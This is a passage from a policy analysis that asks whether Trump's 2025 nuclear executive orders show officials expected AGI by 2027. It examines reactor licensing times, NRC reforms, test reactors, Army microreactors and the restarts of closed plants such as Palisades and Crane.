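Officials' own statements are patchy, which makes it attractive to look at what they did instead. This is the diagnostic form of the mismatch argument. How far the orders show that officials did not expect AGI by 2027 depends on how much less likely a believer would have been to sign them than a sceptic. In terms of odds (the probability that officials expected AGI by 2027 divided by the probability that they did not), Bayes' rule gives

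odds after = odds before × P(orders | belief) / P(orders | no belief).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 30 percent probability that the officials expected AGI by 2027. If an administration of believers had a 60 percent chance of issuing such orders and an administration of sceptics had an 80 percent chance, the observer should lower the 30 percent to about 24 percent. To lower it to 5 percent, the observer would have to think sceptics were about eight times as likely as believers to issue the orders, a ratio that seems much too high.

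The Biden White House set a nuclear target for the middle of the century, although Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, probably took near AGI seriously. Klein (2025) interviewed him about the rapid approach of AGI in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Buchanan was only one adviser, and he gave the interview after leaving office, but his case suggests that a distant nuclear target does not show that nobody in an administration takes near AGI seriously.

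An order is also the work of many people, so there may be no single belief behind it. Kaufman's sources had seen earlier drafts of the NRC order in which the White House proposed to abandon the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that any dose of radiation adds some risk. In the final order, the White House only told the NRC to reconsider the model. The chief executives of Constellation, the largest American nuclear utility, and Oklo, a reactor start-up, stood beside Trump at the signing. One nuclear executive, who spoke to Kaufman anonymously, thought the event was mostly "stock pumping" for reactor companies. Military planners who want secure bases, diplomats who want exports and companies that want quicker licences can all support the same orders without agreeing about AI, or thinking about it at all.

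The stated reasons are also uncertain evidence of motive, because some of them have legal consequences. Calling the test reactors research keeps them under the DOE instead of the NRC, and calling a data centre a critical defence facility gives its power supply a special legal status. A president who wanted reactors for any reason would have had some incentive to use these terms.

AI may have been a fashionable justification for people who had wanted nuclear power for years, as the deletion test suggests. But AI may also have been the main reason some officials gave nuclear power their attention in 2025, and lawyers may then have written the orders around older aims and existing statutes. The texts alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

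Finally, officials can hold a belief without acting on it in energy policy. Vance said he was worried about AI, but he did not support a pause because he thought it might hand the lead to China. An official who expected AGI in 2027 might leave power that can be built quickly to the technology companies, which have the money and a strong incentive to build it. Kratsios told Statecraft that the government should ask what role is left for it when private companies are investing so heavily in AI. He said it controls federal permits and federal land, but that many of the obstacles to data centres and power plants were at state and local level. Nuclear licensing is also federal, and no company can reform it alone. An official with short timelines could therefore reasonably work on it while companies built faster projects, although that official would presumably also hurry the permits for those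 projects.

The diagnostic argument can still rule out the idea that the orders were an emergency programme to power AGI by 2027. Such a programme would have needed large amounts of new electricity by then, and the orders give only one 2027 date for an operating reactor, with no minimum output. The argument also counts against anyone who claims both that AGI will arrive by 2027 and that new reactors will supply the power to build it. None of the officials discussed here is on record as making both claims.

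Most of the officials behind the orders quite likely did not expect AGI by 2027. But the main evidence for this is what Sacks and Krishnan said a few months later, and the orders themselves add little evidence.

### Better evidence of belief

Federal budgets are better evidence of what officials expect than executive orders are, because a choice is more informative when it requires them to give something up and would be a mistake under a different forecast. Kratsios told the Milken Institute that he and Russell Vought, the budget director, write a memo each year on the White House's research priorities, and that agencies use it to plan about $200 billion of spending. If they moved a large part of that money from projects due in the 2030s to projects due within two years, it would be much stronger evidence that they expect AGI soon than a reference to AI in the preamble to an order.

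The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is also a better place to look for a belief in near AGI than its nuclear policy. Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had 180 days from January to produce it, and Trump signed the nuclear orders about two months before it was ready. Kratsios told Statecraft that the plan's almost 100 actions covered innovation, infrastructure and exports. On infrastructure, he wanted data centres and their electricity "as quickly as humanly possible". That goal would suit someone who expected AGI soon or someone who only wanted American companies to sell more AI.

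Preparations for the effects of AGI would be better evidence. A government that expected AI to do most office work within two years would have reason to draw up emergency plans for unemployment. In May 2026, Kratsios talked instead about apprenticeships and getting companies to retrain their workers. He may have had political reasons to avoid alarming people, so private planning documents would be more reliable than an interview. His office's internal response to Anthropic's March 2025 submission would be especially useful, because it would show what officials thought of the forecast before Trump signed the orders.

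The investments of Kratsios's staff would be a poor guide to what they expect from AI, although economists often infer expectations this way. Kratsios told Statecraft that his staff cannot hold shares in anything related to technology. Someone in his office could not own shares in AI companies, whether they were certain that AGI would arrive in 2027 or doubted it.

Officials' responses to changing forecasts would also be useful evidence. During 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. If officials follow and believe such forecasts, the White House should now be putting more effort into power that can arrive within a year or two. Unchanged energy plans would suggest either that officials do not believe the forecasts or that the forecasts have little influence on energy policy.

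## How long a new commercial reactor takes, and what faster licensing changes

Trump's May 2025 orders can bring nuclear power online sooner only by shortening the slow parts of a reactor project, regardless of what officials expected from AI. His firmest deadlines for commercial reactors concern licensing. In November 2026 the NRC finished reviewing an application for four small reactors in Texas within his 18-month limit, which is about half the time such a review usually takes. The owner still says the reactors will probably open in the early 2030s, as it did before the orders.

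### The steps of a reactor project

The table gives recent times for each step and what the orders can do about it.

| Step | Recent examples | What the orders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site, designing the reactor and preparing the application | About seven years of talks with the NRC for the new design in Texas; much less for a repeat of an approved design | Test reactors may settle some design questions early |
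| Construction permit | 18 months to three years | Limit the review to 18 months |
| Final investment decision | At least 14 months after the permit in Texas | Offer federal loans and make licensing less of a gamble |
| Building and commissioning | Under five years at the fastest recent Chinese projects; more than ten at Vogtle in Georgia | Train workers and favour complete designs |
| Commissioning alone, from loading fuel or first criticality | Eight to ten months at Vogtle; more than two years for a new Chinese design | Very little |
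| Operating licence | 18 months under the order, usually during construction | Limit the review to 18 months |
| Fuel | About five years for a new enrichment plant, usually during construction | Release government uranium and support new suppliers |

These times can overlap, because owners can order fuel and apply for the operating licence while they build. Owners who choose a combined licence also need one main review instead of two.

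Suppose a utility decided on the day of the signing to build a large reactor of an approved design. It spends a year preparing its application, receives a combined licence 18 months later and starts building at once. If construction takes about four years and nine months, as in the fastest recent Chinese projects, the reactor opens in August 2032. A three-year review would delay the opening to early 2034. If the NRC met its 18-month limit but construction took as long as it did at Vogtle, the reactor would open in early 2038. In this example, slow construction adds nearly four times as much delay as slow licensing.

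Even the earliest of these dates is well after 2030, and it assumes that an American company could, on its first attempt, build as fast as a Chinese one. The mismatch argument's premise about timing therefore seems to hold for large reactors. Small reactors might be quicker to build, but no American company has yet finished a commercial one.

### How Long Mott got its permit in 18 months

The best-documented test of the new time limit is the Long Mott project. The developer X-energy plans to put four 80-megawatt reactors at Dow's Seadrift chemical complex on the Texas coast. They would supply steam and electricity in place of an ageing fossil-fuel plant. Kovaleski reported in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* that any surplus electricity would go to the grid. The project would therefore add little power for AI, though it is good evidence about licensing.

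X-energy began discussing its design with the NRC in 2018 and announced Dow as its first customer in 2022. Dow's subsidiary applied for a construction permit on 31 March 2025. The NRC's project page, *Long Mott Energy, LLC*, shows that the agency's staff accepted the application on 12 May and set a review schedule on 10 June, 18 days after Trump signed the orders. The staff finished the environmental review in May 2026 and the safety evaluation in October, a month early.

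The NRC issued the permit on 9 November 2026, more than 19 months after Dow applied but three days less than 18 months after the NRC accepted the application. The NRC (2026) called it the third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year.

By the NRC's own account, a typical review takes 36 months, Utility Dive reported in 2025. X-energy had been expecting about 30.

Much of the saving came from the environmental review. The NRC normally writes a full environmental impact statement for a new nuclear plant, which took three to six years in past commercial cases. For Long Mott, the staff first wrote a shorter assessment and concluded that there would be no significant impacts. The assessment took less than a year, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Clears Long Mott's Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. If the staff had found significant impacts, they would have had to write the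 full statement.

Other projects may not be able to get environmental approval the way Long Mott did. Long Mott would stand on an existing industrial site, and its air-cooled condensers need no water intake. Robert Taylor, who runs X-energy's licensing, says in *X-energy gets federal environmental approval for Texas nuclear reactors* that the usual assumption of large impacts is "probably true" for large water-cooled reactors. Trump wants ten reactors of that kind under construction by 2030.

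X-energy also did a lot of the work before the 18 months began. It sent the NRC more than two dozen reports, and by the time Dow applied, the NRC had approved almost all the methods X-energy uses to design the reactor. A company with a new design and no such history should expect a longer review, or several years of preparation before a short one.

It is unclear how much of the speed is due to Executive Order 14300. The NRC set the 18-month schedule just after the order, which suggests the order had some influence. But Kaufman traces much of the reform to the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and X-energy's chief executive, J. Clay Sell, credited six years of changes by Congress.

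The NRC was already getting faster before Trump's May 2025 order. In November 2024 it approved Hermes 2, a small plant from the developer Kairos Power, about 16 months after Kairos applied. That case was easier because the NRC had just reviewed a very similar reactor from the same company. In 2024 the NRC also planned a 27-month safety review of TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming, which it finished about eight months early, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor*. The staff had been working on that review for a year when Trump signed the order.

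### Why the opening date did not move

When Dow (2025) announced its application in April 2025, it thought the permit could take up to 30 months. It said construction could begin "later this decade", with the plant starting up "early next decade". Dow gave the same two dates after receiving the permit in November 2026, as quoted in BIC Magazine's *Dow secures historic permit for advanced nuclear power project in Texas*. The NRC issued the permit about a year sooner than Dow had allowed for, but this had no visible effect on the schedule.

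Dow has not decided whether to build. In 2025, when it already knew about the 18-month schedule, it told Utility Dive that it did not expect to make a final investment decision before 2028. If the NRC had taken its usual 36 months after accepting the application, it would have issued the permit in May 2028. The slower review might therefore have delayed Dow's decision by only a few months, or not at all.

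Dow's decision on whether to go ahead depends on things a regulator can do very little about. Dow must first finish the engineering and take the project to its board. X-energy must complete the detailed design and line up suppliers for the parts that take longest to make, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*. Edward Stones, a Dow vice president, told the local paper that the company would consider "competitiveness, execution readiness, and capital affordability" (Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*).

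Dow might hesitate because of the likely cost. Kaufman reports that X-energy and the DOE agreed to split equally an estimated total of up to $2.4 billion. That is $7,500 per kilowatt of capacity, although the money also helps pay for a fuel factory that could serve other plants. The government's half makes Dow's decision easier, but Dow would still be paying for the first plant of its kind, and such plants often cost more than their owners expect.

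The early permit could still help. Dow plans to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, which would have been harder with the review unfinished. X-energy's next project, in Washington state, can reuse much of the safety work. Investors may also be more willing to back reactors if licensing times are predictable, which would lead to more applications without making any single project much faster. These benefits would mainly affect plants that open in the mid-2030s or later.

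People in the industry disagree about how much licensing holds them back. Joe Dominguez, who runs Constellation, called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem when President Trump signed orders to overhaul the NRC in May 2025 (NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). X-energy told POWER Magazine a year later that the NRC was less of an obstacle than some people believed. Neither was neutral, since Dominguez was standing beside Trump, who had just attacked the NRC, and X-energy was still waiting for the NRC to finish its safety review.

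The record of past licences supports X-energy's view. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors at eight sites, and owners finished only the two at Vogtle. South Carolina's utilities abandoned two more in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Most of the other licence holders never started building, largely because gas had become cheap and demand was flat. Since the NRC approved 12 reactors that nobody finished, licence refusals cannot be the main reason for the decline that Trump complained of in Executive Order 14300.

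### Fuel

Long Mott also needs fuel that hardly anyone makes. Its reactors run on HALEU, which X-energy would seal inside ceramic-coated particles and pack into graphite balls. The NRC licensed X-energy's fuel factory in Tennessee in February 2026, three months ahead of schedule. The Department of Energy's *TRISO-X Receives NRC Special Nuclear Material License for Advanced Fuel Fabrication Facility* gives the factory's planned output as 700,000 balls a year, enough for 11 such reactors, or nearly three plants like Long Mott.

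The factory still needs enriched uranium. The DOE has promised X-energy some HALEU from government supplies for the first cores, but later plants will need a commercial source. The orders' fuel bank and support for enrichment could shorten the wait there if the suppliers are ready in time.

Enrichment plants also have long lead times. Orano, a French company, applied in March 2026 to build one in Tennessee and expects it to open in 2031. The NRC planned to finish its review by April 2027 but postponed this to June because Orano was late with its answers and the plant had less in common with an earlier design than the NRC had expected (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026)). Orano says the delay doesn't affect the opening date. The plant would enrich uranium to at most 8 percent, which is too low for X-energy's reactors, which need about 15.5 percent.

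### Vogtle and faster projects abroad

The most recent large reactors that an American company finished are Units 3 and 4 at Vogtle, which together produce about 2.2 GW. The owners applied for a combined licence in March 2008, and the NRC granted it in February 2012. They planned to open the reactors in 2016 and 2017, but Unit 3 opened on 31 July 2023 and Unit 4 on 29 April 2024, each about seven years late. An 18-month licence review would have saved roughly 28 months of the 15 years between the application and Unit 3's opening, or less if the owners had not been ready to build sooner.

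Accounts of the cost differ in what they count. The owners first expected to pay about $14 billion and ended up paying about $31 billion, including financing. They also spent $3.7 billion that they received from Toshiba after its subsidiary Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 and gave up the construction contract. The overrun was about $17 billion for the owners, or about $21 billion in all.

This is close to the $18 billion overrun that some accounts give. Others give an overrun of more than $30 billion, but that figure is probably the total cost, since an overrun that large would imply a total of at least $44 billion.

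Vogtle cost roughly $14,000 to $16,000 per kilowatt. Its builders started before they had finished the detailed design, then had to redo work with a labour force that had not built a reactor for decades. Executive Order 14302 sensibly requires complete designs, but if owners hurried to start ten reactors by 2030, they could begin building before the designs were complete.

Some builders abroad have been much faster. Chinese companies took about four years and nine months to bring each of Units 5 and 6 at the Tianwan plant from first concrete to commercial operation. They had experienced crews and a steady supply of orders, which American builders would take years to acquire. In the United Arab Emirates, which had no nuclear industry, Korean companies took nearly nine years to build the first reactor at Barakah and about nine to build the fourth.

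New designs have taken a long time to build even in China. The reactor most similar to X-energy's is at a Chinese plant in Shidaowan, and Kaufman describes it as the only commercial reactor that uses the same kind of fuel. Construction began in December 2012, and the plant entered commercial operation 11 years later, in December 2023. More than two of those years came after the reactor first sustained a chain reaction. X-energy can learn from that experience, but Dow hopes to start construction late this decade and open its plant early in the next, which leaves much less time for problems.

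### Other commercial projects

TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, is further along than Dow. Its Natrium plant will have a 345-megawatt reactor and a tank of molten salt that stores heat so that the plant can vary its output. TerraPower applied for a permit in March 2024, began work on the non-nuclear parts of the site that June, and received the permit on 4 March 2026. Starting early on the parts that need no nuclear permit is one of the few ways to save time without the regulator's help.

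TerraPower still needs an operating licence, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. In 2022, before the NRC received its application, the company delayed the planned opening by at least two years, from 2028 to 2030, because the only commercial supplier of its fuel, HALEU, was Russian.

Kairos Power received its permit for Hermes 2 in Tennessee in November 2024. The plant follows the Hermes test reactor, which will produce heat but no electricity. In August 2025 Kairos, Google and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, announced plans for Hermes 2 to supply up to 50 megawatts to the TVA's grid from 2030. This is the clearest case of a new reactor directly linked to AI, but 50 megawatts is about a twentieth of what the largest data centre already uses for computing.

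The TVA applied in May 2025 to build a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, and hopes to open it in the early 2030s. The NRC held the project's mandatory hearing under a new procedure that it says saves two to three months. Clinch River was probably the second of the three advanced reactors to receive a permit in 2026, after Natrium and before Long Mott.

If all four of these projects succeeded, they would add about 1 GW, or as much as one large reactor.

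In October 2025, the government announced an $80 billion partnership with Westinghouse and its owners, Brookfield and Cameco. Under the announced terms, the government earns its share of Westinghouse's profits only after it has made a final investment decision and signed contracts for $80 billion of reactors. The announcement committed nobody to a particular plant, so it was an earlier step than Dow's permit.

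At Vogtle's cost, $80 billion would pay for about five large reactors. It would pay for ten only if Westinghouse built them for $8 billion each, around half of what each Vogtle reactor cost. Costs usually fall as builders gain experience, but halving them across the first ten reactors would be remarkable.

### What the NRC has changed

The NRC approved its best-known new rule, Part 53, on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. The older rules, Parts 50 and 52, were developed around water-cooled reactors and often prescribe particular safety features. Under Part 53, an applicant proposes its own measures of risk and shows that its design is safe enough using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each kind of accident is and how much harm it would do. Companies can choose whether to use Part 53 (Campbell 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*).

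Natrium, Long Mott and Clinch River all used Part 50, so Part 53 does not explain the quick reviews so far. X-energy preferred Part 50 because it allows changes to a new design during construction. Part 53 originated with Congress rather than Trump, when Congress told the NRC in 2019 to develop new licensing procedures for advanced reactors (Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026)).

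The wholesale revision that Trump ordered was due in final form by 23 November 2026, but the NRC had finished only parts of it. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in September that the overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The largest piece is a 553-page licensing proposal reported in July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization*), which the NRC does not appear to have finalized.

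The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has finished a rule on contested hearings, in which members of the public or groups challenge an application. These hearings often took years, partly because they didn't start until the staff had completed the technical review. They will now begin as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts that a challenger has raised a valid issue. The NRC aims to complete most of them in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

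The rule covers hearings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026, so it has not yet shortened any. The final version was milder than the draft because the NRC dropped plans to restrict representation by non-lawyers and to make challengers argue their whole case before it had agreed to hear them (National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026)).

Faster licensing has also helped existing reactors. The NRC recently renewed two sets of licences in under 12 months each, compared with more than 18 months for earlier reviews. The renewals keep over 2.5 GW on the grid for another 20 years, more than twice the combined output of the four new projects.

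### Objections about safety and staff

In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets developers reuse test data from DOE and military reactors when they apply for a commercial licence. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy agencies, feared that classified data would weaken civilian oversight and that the DOE and the military accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and added a passage confirming that safety standards had not changed (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

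That reply is harder to give about radiation, where the NRC is proposing to change a standard. The Associated Press' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reported in July that the NRC wanted to abandon a principle that had minimised people's exposure for 50 years. Part 53 had already left out the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable". Guerra and Khlaaf warned of this change in 2025. Long Mott shows that the NRC can meet the 18-month limit under the old radiation standard, which weakens any argument that faster licensing requires a new one.

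The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, objected that the orders had "compromised the political independence" of the NRC, partly because the agency must now send its proposed rules to the White House for approval. Nieh told Reuters that the NRC had not lost its independence and still made its own regulatory decisions. Both could be largely right, because the White House can influence the rules that apply to every reactor while leaving the decision on a particular reactor to the NRC.

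Nieh also said that the NRC would take longer than 18 months if safety required it. Under Trump's order, the time limit can pause only for a failure by the applicant, so a difficult review could force the NRC to choose between keeping Nieh's promise and following the order. The Long Mott review went smoothly, so the NRC did not face that choice.

Staffing is the most immediate threat to the timetable. The NRC has been losing staff faster than normal, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The NRC still finished its 2026 reviews early, but it was handling only a few new designs at once.

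The NRC is also reducing the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts who check its safety reviews. Under a rule published on 17 November, the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" issues and would need only seven members; it has recently had nine. The NRC expects the change to save $16.1 million in total, or about $350,000 to $390,000 a year (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)), which is very little compared with the cost of a reactor. The committee will still examine new designs, where its advice is most useful.

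### Whether 400 GW by 2050 is feasible

Trump's target of 400 GW by 2050 would demand far more of the NRC and the builders. Very little of the extra 300 GW can open before 2030, so builders would need to add an average of about 15 GW a year over the following 20 years. That is more than 40 percent above the reported American record of 10.5 GW, set in 1974. If large additions began only in 2035, the average would be 20 GW a year.

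These figures depend on every existing reactor running until 2050, when the oldest will be about 80. If owners closed 20 GW of this capacity, builders would need to add another 1 GW a year from 2030.

If each plant took six years to build, opening a steady 15 GW a year would also require about 90 GW under construction at any time. Ten large reactors under construction by 2030 would be about an eighth of that. The United States would need to open 13 or 14 large reactors a year, or 47 plants the size of Long Mott. By comparison, China, which has the world's largest nuclear programme, has approved about ten reactors a year since 2022.

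Building 15 GW a year at Vogtle's cost to its owners would take about $210 billion a year. Halving the cost would reduce this to about $105 billion, roughly 15 percent of what the large technology companies were on course to spend on data centres in 2026. The country could raise that much if investors expected adequate returns.

The NRC's workload would be manageable by comparison. If most applications covered two large reactors each, the agency would receive about seven applications a year and have ten under review at any time. It would need a larger number of experienced reviewers than it has now, but the White House has proposed reducing that number.

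## How much nuclear power can arrive before 2030

Even at Chinese construction speeds, a large American reactor begun today would not open before 2030. Nuclear output could still grow a little by then, because companies are building very small reactors, reopening closed ones and raising the output of running ones. If these projects stay on schedule, they will add about 3 GW by the end of 2029, roughly what one very large AI data centre needs. At the end of November 2026, none of them appeared to have delivered electricity.

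### The test reactors of summer 2026

Trump's earliest reactor deadline was 4 July 2026, by which he aimed to bring three test reactors to criticality. Four reactors had reached criticality by then, and a fifth followed in August.

| Reactor | Critical on | Power | What remains before it leads to electricity sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | 4 June | Zero-power test | Later reactors that generate electricity, then an NRC licence |
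| Valar Ward 250 | 22 June | No figure in the DOE's announcements | Generating electricity, then an NRC licence |
| Deployable Energy Unity | 30 June | Zero-power test of a 1 MW design | Tests up to full power, then an NRC licence |
| Aalo-X | 4 July | Zero-power test of a 10 MW design | A second reactor with a turbine, then an NRC licence for commercial plants |
| Oklo Groves | 5 August | No figure in the DOE's announcement | Not applicable, since the commercial version will make isotopes |

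Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, at Idaho National Laboratory, was the first reactor in the Trump administration's pilot program to start a chain reaction. *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone to ramp up nuclear* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes the laboratory's director, John Wagner, as saying the reaction ran at "essentially no measurable energy output". The Mark-0 will not sell electricity, but the Department of Energy (2026) described the test as a basis for later reactors that could generate it "in 2027 and beyond".

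The DOE declared Trump's goal met when Deployable Energy's Unity became the third reactor to reach criticality, late on 30 June. That count was generous, because Nuclear News' *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* (2026) pointed out that Unity was not in the pilot programme Trump had ordered. It belonged to the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, which the DOE set up later to offer the same kind of authorisation to more companies. Aalo Atomics then removed the doubt by bringing the pilot programme's own third reactor to criticality at 12:20 a.m. on 4 July.

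Oklo's Groves reactor, in Lockhart, Texas, is the least relevant to electricity. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026), Oklo will use what it learns from Groves to design a reactor that makes isotopes for medicine, industry and research. Oklo's agreement to supply Meta with 1.2 GW concerns different reactors.

### What a zero-power test shows

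The chain reaction in a critical reactor can run steadily at a very low rate. One watt of heat takes about 31 billion fissions a second, and a reactor that generates 10 megawatts of electricity has to produce roughly 30 million watts of heat. At a few watts the fuel stays cool and very little radioactive material builds up, so a developer can run the test without showing that the cooling system can handle full power.

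Jake Kincer and Natalie Houghtalen (2026), writing for the clean-energy group ClearPath, support the pilot programme but note that zero-power criticality, which physicists first achieved in 1942 with "a pile of bricks", is many steps away from reliable commercial power. They think the programme mainly produces data and experience. The companies had to find suppliers, obtain fuel, train operators and manage a construction project, all of which should help with the next reactor.

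The tests are good evidence that small companies can build quickly under DOE authorisation, which few people in the industry would have predicted in May 2025. Deployable Energy says it took about 150 days from starting its project to reaching criticality. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that Aalo took eight months from breaking ground. Oklo took less than a year on a previously undeveloped site.

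These reactors are weaker evidence of how quickly anyone can authorise and build one that sells power. A reactor that barely warms up avoids many of the hardest safety questions, so the DOE had less to check. The steps after criticality can also be slow. They took more than two years at China's Shidaowan plant, although it is far larger than these reactors.

Some of the speed may also have come from weaker rules. KBIA's *The view from the proving grounds for next-generation nuclear reactors* (2026), an NPR report, says the DOE dropped hundreds of pages of requirements without telling the public. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told NPR he had "no confidence" in the DOE's oversight and worried about lower standards for radiation, security and contamination.

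Developers who want to sell electricity commercially will still need to satisfy the NRC. On 23 November 2026 the NRC published guidance for designs that the DOE or the military has already authorised. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes it as a voluntary roadmap to the NRC's requirements. The guidance may save applicants some work, but no company has yet used it to get a licence.

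### A reactor on DOE land by November 2027

Aalo has the most specific plan for meeting the goal of operating a reactor at a DOE site by 23 November 2027. It is working on a second reactor in Idaho, which should generate 10 megawatts and power an adjacent data centre in 2027. According to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026), Aalo has chosen a supplier for the turbine and generator. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, will provide the data centre. The Russian-language article *Первый ИИ-центр обработки данных с атомным реактором* (2026) reported that, if the demonstration works, the two companies hope to start installing 50-megawatt plants at Crusoe's commercial sites by the end of 2029.

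The deadline is less than 17 months after Aalo's zero-power test. In that time the company must build a reactor hot enough to make steam, connect it to a turbine and run the two together. Its first reactor took eight months, so the schedule isn't absurd, but that reactor didn't have to make steam. A delay into 2028 would not be surprising.

Even if Aalo succeeds, its reactor would count towards the order's goal only if the DOE decided that it did. The goal concerns the first site the energy secretary selects for AI and other critical needs. In autumn 2025 the DOE asked companies to propose AI data centres at four of its sites, including the one in Idaho. The DOE's *One Year After Executive Orders, U.S. Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2026) called the proposals strong but named no winner. The DOE had also invited proposals that used other kinds of energy, so some of these data centres may never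 use a reactor.

Other reactors could be running in Idaho by then. Antares expects to generate electricity in 2027, and in May 2026 the DOE said Radiant Industries was on track to test its 1-megawatt Kaleidos reactor there before the end of the year. The military's prototype mobile reactor, Project Pele, should be completed in 2027 but will not sell electricity. At least one reactor therefore seems fairly likely to produce some electricity on DOE land by the deadline. The amount would be tiny, since Aalo's 10 megawatts is less than 1 percent of what Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, can already draw.

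### A reactor at a military base by September 2028

The Army plans to meet its deadline of 30 September 2028 through its Janus programme. On 26 August 2026 it chose five companies and matched each with a base. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026), the government will contribute up to $2.2 billion over five fiscal years, and the Army expects the companies to build more than 20 microreactors in total.

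Only one of these has to be running by the deadline. Jeff Waksman, a senior Army official for energy, told reporters that the five companies would definitely not all have a reactor running by then, but that the Army had a "very practical pathway" to at least one (MeriTalk, *Army Selects 5 Vendors, 5 Sites for Janus Program*). The Army pays each company only when it reaches a milestone, and can move money from a company that falls behind to another. Federal News Network's *Army awards $2.2B in contracts for nuclear microreactors* (2026) quotes Waksman calling the companies' timelines "aggressive but plausible" and acknowledging a "very real chance" that one or more of them will fail.

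Having several companies raises the chance that at least one will meet the deadline. BWXT does not plan to break ground until late 2028, which leaves four that might succeed. If each had a one-in-four chance, and their chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be about 68 percent. But a shortage of specialised fuel or a slow Army licensing process could delay several companies at once, so the true probability is lower than a calculation assuming independence would give, whatever the individual odds.

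The expected output is again very small. World Nuclear News' *US Army selects five microreactor techs for deployment* (2026) lists 1 megawatt per Radiant reactor, about 5 for the basic General Atomics design and 20 for BWXT's. The BWXT design should start operating in the early 2030s, so the first reactor to meet the deadline might supply between 1 and 5 megawatts. Radiant says it will deploy 15 reactors for the Army by 2030, and a separate Air Force project at Eielson in Alaska could add up to 5 megawatts in the late 2020s. With one General Atomics reactor, the total would be about 25 megawatts.

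This power would also be expensive. Radiant's agreement is worth up to $750 million for up to 15 megawatts, or $50,000 per kilowatt, more than three times what Vogtle cost. That sum includes developing the reactor, so later units should be cheaper, but Waksman said nobody knows what microreactors will cost. The Army is willing to pay a lot because it wants bases to keep working when the grid fails. An AI company that needs a gigawatt would have to buy a thousand microreactors, and it doesn't have the Army's reason to pay so much for them.

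### Restarting closed plants

Nearly all the nuclear power that could arrive by the end of 2027 would come from two old reactors that their owners closed because the reactors were losing money.

Palisades, an 805-megawatt plant in Michigan, is the furthest along. On 30 November 2026 its owner, Holtec, announced that workers had loaded all the fuel and closed the reactor vessel. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that the plant was in "cold shutdown", with its cooling water at atmospheric pressure and below 93°C. Holtec still had to finish testing the safety systems, heat and pressurise the water, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. Raising the reactor to full power would take several more weeks.

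Holtec originally planned for Palisades to generate power in autumn 2025. Inspectors then found about 1,400 cracked tubes in the steam generators, which needed repairs. In September 2026 a fuel assembly tipped 30 degrees after workers had put it in place, and they had to build a special machine to retrieve it. In late October Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the plant could restart by the end of November, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). The plant missed that date and Holtec no longer gives one, though Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026) reports that the company has a contract to sell power by 1 March 2027.

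AI companies have no claim on that power. A Holtec spokesman said in WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026) that two rural electricity co-operatives will take all of it. The restart could still help data centres indirectly, by leaving more of the region's other electricity for them.

The 835-megawatt Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which Constellation has renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center, has an AI customer in Microsoft. In September 2026 Constellation said the restart was ahead of schedule and on track for 2027. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported that the NRC had just finished its environmental review, but that Constellation still needed an exemption and three licence amendments.

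Crane might be ready before the grid is. PJM, the regional grid operator, agreed to reconnect the plant from 2027 but found that the power lines might not be able to carry its full output safely until after 2030. In June 2026 federal energy regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid rights to Crane from two old units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) quotes the regulators as finding that this could make Crane "fully operational before December 31, 2030", which is much weaker than a promise of full output in 2027.

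The third restart is Duane Arnold in Iowa, a joint project of NextEra and Google. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* reports that it is expected to supply 615 megawatts in 2029. The three plants together would supply about 2.25 gigawatts.

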